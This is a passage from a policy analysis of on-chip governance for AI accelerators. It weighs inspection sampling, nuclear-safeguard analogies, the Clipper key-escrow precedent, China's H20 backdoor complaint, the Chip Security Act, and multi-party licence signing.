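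- **The register is complete.** Inspectors draw their sample from a list, and a chip that isn't on the list has no chance of selection.
- **Misses are independent.** The 78% figure treats each check as a separate coin toss. If there is instead a 50% chance that the owner has a method the inspectors can't see at all, the overall probability is half of 95%, or about 48%, and extra checks barely improve it.

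The last assumption is weakest against a state, which can test its forgeries on its own copies of the seal before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors could use several unrelated methods in response, including taking a few chips away to cut open and image. Destroying all 300 chips in a sample would cost about $11 million, or 0.3% of the value of a 100,000-chip fleet. The parties to a treaty could afford that, although finding enough laboratory time might be hard.

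Honest owners also need protection from mistakes. If a check wrongly flags one unaltered chip in a hundred, a sample of 300 unaltered chips will produce about three false alarms. Inspectors would need a slower, more reliable second test before anyone revoked a key or accused a government of cheating.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Ansari bases the case for tamper evidence on how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images, but it doesn't try to make diversion physically impossible. A country that cheats has to get past all of these checks at once.

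Ansari finds AI counterparts for most of these nuclear safeguards. A chip register would correspond to nuclear accounts, power monitoring would resemble environmental sampling, and inspectors would visit data centres. The register looks achievable because fewer than two dozen factories could produce the relevant generations of advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors might then detect an altered chip from a broken seal, an odd cross-section under the microscope or a record that doesn't match.

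Inspectors could start now, whereas Ansari expects the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Governments may also find inspection easier to accept than a foreign off-switch, since few countries would have joined the IAEA if it could shut down their reactors remotely.

Ansari acknowledges limits to the comparison with nuclear safeguards. Border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but a crate of accelerators looks like any other electronics. A trained model can also leave the country as a file. The IAEA system took decades to build and still has gaps. Physical inspection takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous, so the altered chips might finish a training run between visits. The resin-encased bank modules had this problem on a smaller scale, since inspectors could see the damage only after the keys had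 been extracted.

The main objection is that inspection depends on consent. A government that no longer cares about exposure can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002 before testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. Tamper-evident accelerators would keep working for such a government. The inspectors would at least have given other countries a warning, and Ansari could fairly reply that nuclear safeguards have never offered more than that. But a warning is useful only if those countries can respond in time, and they would have less time to respond to a cluster that is already running than to a weapons programme that still has to make its material.

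Inspectors won't see a smuggled chip in use, but they can check the buyers who declared chips, since smuggled chips often pass through them. A missing chip is also easier to spot than an altered one. If a buyer has sold 1% of a registered fleet, the same 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty slot. This should deter an established cloud company that plans to stay in business much more than a shell company that sells everything and closes before the first visit.

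## When the governance mechanism is itself called a backdoor

On-chip governance gives someone other than the owner privileged access to query or restrict a chip. Smugglers will try to break it, but honest owners worry that a government, vendor or intruder might misuse it. Customers who expect such misuse may buy another company's chips.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls well enough to defeat a wiretap. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the US government persuaded AT&T to replace it with a version containing Clipper, a new government-designed chip, and agreed to buy a significant quantity.

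Clipper offered strong encryption but kept a way for the police to listen. This arrangement was called key escrow, because a third party held a copy of the keys. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains how it was meant to work:

1. The factory gave each chip its own secret key and split a copy into two parts. One part went to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to one in the Treasury.
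2. With each call, the chip sent an encrypted package containing its serial number and a locked copy of the key for that call.
3. Police with a wiretap and a court order read the serial number and asked both agencies for their parts.
4. The two parts together unlocked the key for the call, and so the conversation.

Using Clipper was voluntary, even for federal agencies. The main incentive the government offered was easier export. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, but companies could freely sell Clipper products abroad.

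In 1994 Blaze found that users could keep Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that government researchers had known a determined user could do this and had accepted it. It added that anyone trying to avoid the police would be more likely to use a product without escrow.

People now cite this episode against governed AI chips, sometimes inaccurately. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, writes that Blaze's flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". But Blaze's paper, which NIST quoted, said that his methods did not let an attacker read anyone's encrypted traffic. The flaw let users escape the government's control, much as Nvidia's customers later escaped its mining limiter. It is therefore stronger evidence that users will evade a governance function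 than that strangers will break in through one. Blaze did think the database of keys would attract eavesdroppers, but so few people used Clipper that it was never a very valuable target.

Only AT&T made a full product with the Clipper chip. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 telephone devices in four models, only two of which contained Clipper. The Clipper-only model went mostly to the US government. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even without the flaw, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required special hardware.

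MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) dates the government's retreat from Clipper to July 1994, and EFF considers it dead by 1996. Officials still promoted revised forms of escrow for another year or so. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that the decisive factor was industry's warning that foreigners would not buy escrowed products. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed the policy, and the European Commission rejected it in October 1997.

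A dozen people's memories are not conclusive evidence, and one former NSA official gave more credit to court rulings. Stewart Baker, the agency's former general counsel, also recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's warning. The warning seems to have worked without anyone testing it, which should concern a regulator who has good technical answers but hasn't persuaded foreign buyers.

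Abandoning escrow did less harm than officials had feared. Blaze reports that US investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence because they had found other ways to get it. Before requiring a lock in every accelerator, a government should likewise ask what registries and inspections could achieve without one.

### China's complaint about the H20

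Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market under US export limits. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the United States lifted a block on H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator demanded that the company explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents.

The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and a supposed revelation by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Translations differ on what those experts said. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), they said that the chips "have location tracking". In Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, they say only that the technologies are "already mature", which could mean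 that Nvidia was able to add them but hadn't.

Neither version includes a test of an H20 or identifies a hidden function. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement had so little detail. The public evidence does not support the accusation against the H20.

China had better grounds to worry about future chips. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), public since May, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and the bill did not rule out a kill switch. CNAS had already proposed licences that a regulator could decline to renew. A Chinese official who read these documents could reasonably conclude that some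 Americans wanted a way to disable exported chips remotely.

Beijing also had a commercial motive, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reports that by December 2025 Beijing was considering making buyers explain why domestic chips would not meet their needs. This makes it hard to tell how much of the resistance came from fear of a backdoor. The article also cites reports that US authorities had secretly put trackers in shipments of AI servers. If those reports are true, any vendor's assurances are harder to believe.

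### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia denied that its chips have a backdoor for remote access or control, and then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that nobody should build one. It points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres. It argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers, and that the law has always required companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them. It also rejects the comparison with software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because that software is optional and the user controls it.

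The point about a single failure is persuasive against a command that could turn off every GPU at once. But Nvidia's customers already depend on the company's signing key, because its recent data-centre GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Anyone who stole that key could sign firmware that disabled the chips, though they would still have to get it installed. Nvidia discloses this arrangement, and customers accept it because it protects them from other people's firmware. So the objection has to be about what the controller can do and whether the customer agreed to it, rather than about central control itself.

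Nvidia's distinction between optional software and hardware controls has also become less clear. In December 2025 it described its new monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as "customer-installed", but the software is now becoming compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, which risk their relationship with Nvidia if they refuse it.

### Whether the Chip Security Act forbids a kill switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it contains no backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. According to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), the March committee text ensures that the required mechanisms don't affect how a chip functions.

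The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, says only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside an approved area). This clause doesn't ban either one. The amendment would let Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

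A lawyer could still argue that Congress plainly didn't want a kill switch, and Commerce might lose in court if it ordered one. But Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly barring the Secretary from requiring one, which would also be easier to explain to a foreign customer. The final text of the defence bill may be clearer.

The amendment includes some useful protections. Before requiring enhancements, Commerce would have to examine whether they might introduce new vulnerabilities and estimate the cost of defeating the enhancements at scale. That estimate is close to *F*/*N* + *c*, the cost per chip that matters most in the earlier cases.

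Supporters also say that location data would stay with companies unless there was evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Such a record would help investigators, but a buyer who opposes US government tracking has reason to object to it.

### Reporting and control

The supporters' technical argument is stronger than their legal one. A ping-based location check only requires a signed reply from the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the software for it couldn't read the owner's data, slow the chip or turn it off, and that the owner would control the software. The Fund uses Nvidia's words, that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the first word of Nvidia's phrase, "optional", which wouldn't describe a check that the law requires.

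Still, a location check can work even if the owner controls the software and the regulator has no power over the chip. If the owner blocks the check, the chip fails it, and the regulator can then send an inspector.

Critics say that even this much is dangerous. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that tracking could expose sensitive sites. The supporters' figure for accuracy is about 50 miles, and a circle of that radius covers

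π × 50² ≈ 7,900 square miles

which wouldn't reveal a secret building. A central register of owners and addresses would be far more useful to a spy, so it needs more protection than the ping does.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that the same chips go into American government and military systems. The June text exempts chips in the United States from the requirement, but the exemption wouldn't remove the software. A vendor could ship the software switched off and turn it on only for exports.

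Reporting software can also contain bugs. The 2025 flaw in AMI's server management firmware let attackers bypass a login and take full control of the machine. A location check is much simpler than that firmware, and engineers can reduce the danger by keeping the code short and passing messages through the owner's computers instead of connecting the chip directly to the internet. But they can't guarantee that no bug will ever turn a reporting function into a control channel.

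The risks grow once the function can change what the chip does:

| Function | What the authorised party can do | What an intruder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Learn roughly where the chip is | Learn the same |
| Attestation | Learn which firmware the chip runs | Find chips with known flaws |
| Expiring licence | Stop the chip by not renewing | Stop chips by blocking renewals, or free them with a stolen key |
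| Required firmware update | Change how the chip works | The same, with a stolen signing key |

A foreign hospital or bank could lose its computing because an American official declined to sign a licence file. Supporters could say that a licence isn't a kill switch because it involves no "off" signal, but that difference would mean little to the hospital or bank. Petrie's thousands of off-switches make the problem more serious, because an owner couldn't bypass them even if the regulator were wrong.

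Nobody even has to act maliciously. Suppose 100,000 chips use seven-day licences, their renewal dates are evenly spread and owners renew on the last day. If the licensing office goes offline for one day,

100,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 14,300

chips will stop. With 90-day licences, about 1,100 would. Owners could avoid this by collecting each licence two weeks early, but a thief who took the chip would then get up to two extra weeks of use. Every margin that protects an honest owner from an outage also helps a smuggler.

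Required firmware updates give the vendor the most power. If a chip won't run old firmware, as CNAS proposes, its owner has to accept whatever the vendor signs next, which could be a version that turns a location check into a geofence. So a promise that a mechanism will only report information is unreliable unless something limits what later updates can do.

One safeguard is to deny outsiders any remote write access, so that a distant server can query the chip but can't change its settings or firmware. The owner would install updates and carry licences to the machine. This stops a remote intruder from disabling a fleet directly, but the owner must still install each compulsory update eventually. A public waiting period before each update becomes compulsory would give customers time to examine it, but for an urgent security fix it would also give attackers time to study the flaw.

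### How many people should have to agree

Clipper's designers split each key between two agencies so that neither could eavesdrop on its own. Because both agencies belonged to the same government, the split did little to reassure people who distrusted that government.

Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, and they could come from different countries. Requiring more approvals made Clipper's escrowed keys harder to abuse. Requiring more signatures would make licences harder to forge, but it would also make it easier to stop somebody's chips, because each regulator could withhold its signature.

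If there are *n* regulators and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one. To stop a chip, *n* − *k* + 1 regulators must refuse. With five regulators:

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures would give every regulator its own kill switch. Requiring three of the five seems a sensible compromise, provided the five are really independent of one another.

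An agreement between only two countries has no such middle option. If both must sign, either can shut down the other's chips, and if one signature is enough, each can license its own chips without the other's consent. The two would have to bring in third parties they both trust, or settle for reporting and inspection.

### Publishing the mechanism

The government kept Clipper's cipher secret until 1998, after it had abandoned the project. It did let several outside experts with security clearances examine the cipher. With limited time and resources, they found no serious shortcut for breaking it. The weakness Blaze found was in the part that enforced the government's access. Similarly, the top certificate for IBM's 4758 didn't cover the banking software that leaked its keys. An audit of a governed chip should therefore cover everything that can affect the governance function, including the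 update process and the factory test functions.

Blaze made his discovery after the NSA gave him samples of a related device and agreed to let him publish his findings. The policy was good but came too late, because AT&T was already selling Clipper products. Governments could give researchers sample accelerators before making a mechanism compulsory.

One objection to publication is that it also helps smugglers, and secrecy has sometimes delayed attackers. Apple's hidden registers seem to have escaped public notice for about five years, and the man who broke the Xbox One had to invent new tools because he couldn't see activity inside it. But the spies knew about Apple's registers when the phones' owners did not. Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either, as VIA's datasheet showed.

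Secrecy mainly adds to *F*, the one-off cost of developing an attack. If it added $10 million, an owner with 100,000 accelerators would pay only $100 more per chip, which wouldn't deter anyone with chips worth $37,500 each. An owner with 100 chips would pay $100,000 more per chip, so secrecy could stop a small smuggler from doing the research alone. That protection would end once somebody else sold or published the method. This favours publishing the design and relying on measures that raise *c*, the cost of attacking each further chip. The signing keys, and perhaps the exact positions of some tamper sensors, would stay secret.

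Buyers would also need evidence that the chips they received matched the published design. They could use the sampling that Petrie proposes for regulators and have a laboratory of their choice take apart a few chips from each shipment. A large foreign cloud company could afford this, and a government could do it for smaller buyers.

Openness about how a mechanism works can address the fear of a hidden function, which was the substance of China's complaint about the H20. Buyers can still object to a function they know about, because even a buyer who has read every line of the licensing code depends on the regulator to renew the licence.

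How many buyers would reject the chips depends on what else they can get. Clipper competed with encryption software that cost almost nothing, whereas good accelerators are expensive and scarce. Many buyers would probably tolerate a location check, especially if it got them chips that export rules would otherwise deny them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects verification to open markets this way, and the June text would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips that include it. Letting a foreign government stop the chips would be a much larger concession, and it would give governments a strong reason to pay for alternatives. The June text partly addresses this by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available without them. A waiver would protect American sales, but it would mean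 giving up the mechanism when smugglers had other chips to choose from.
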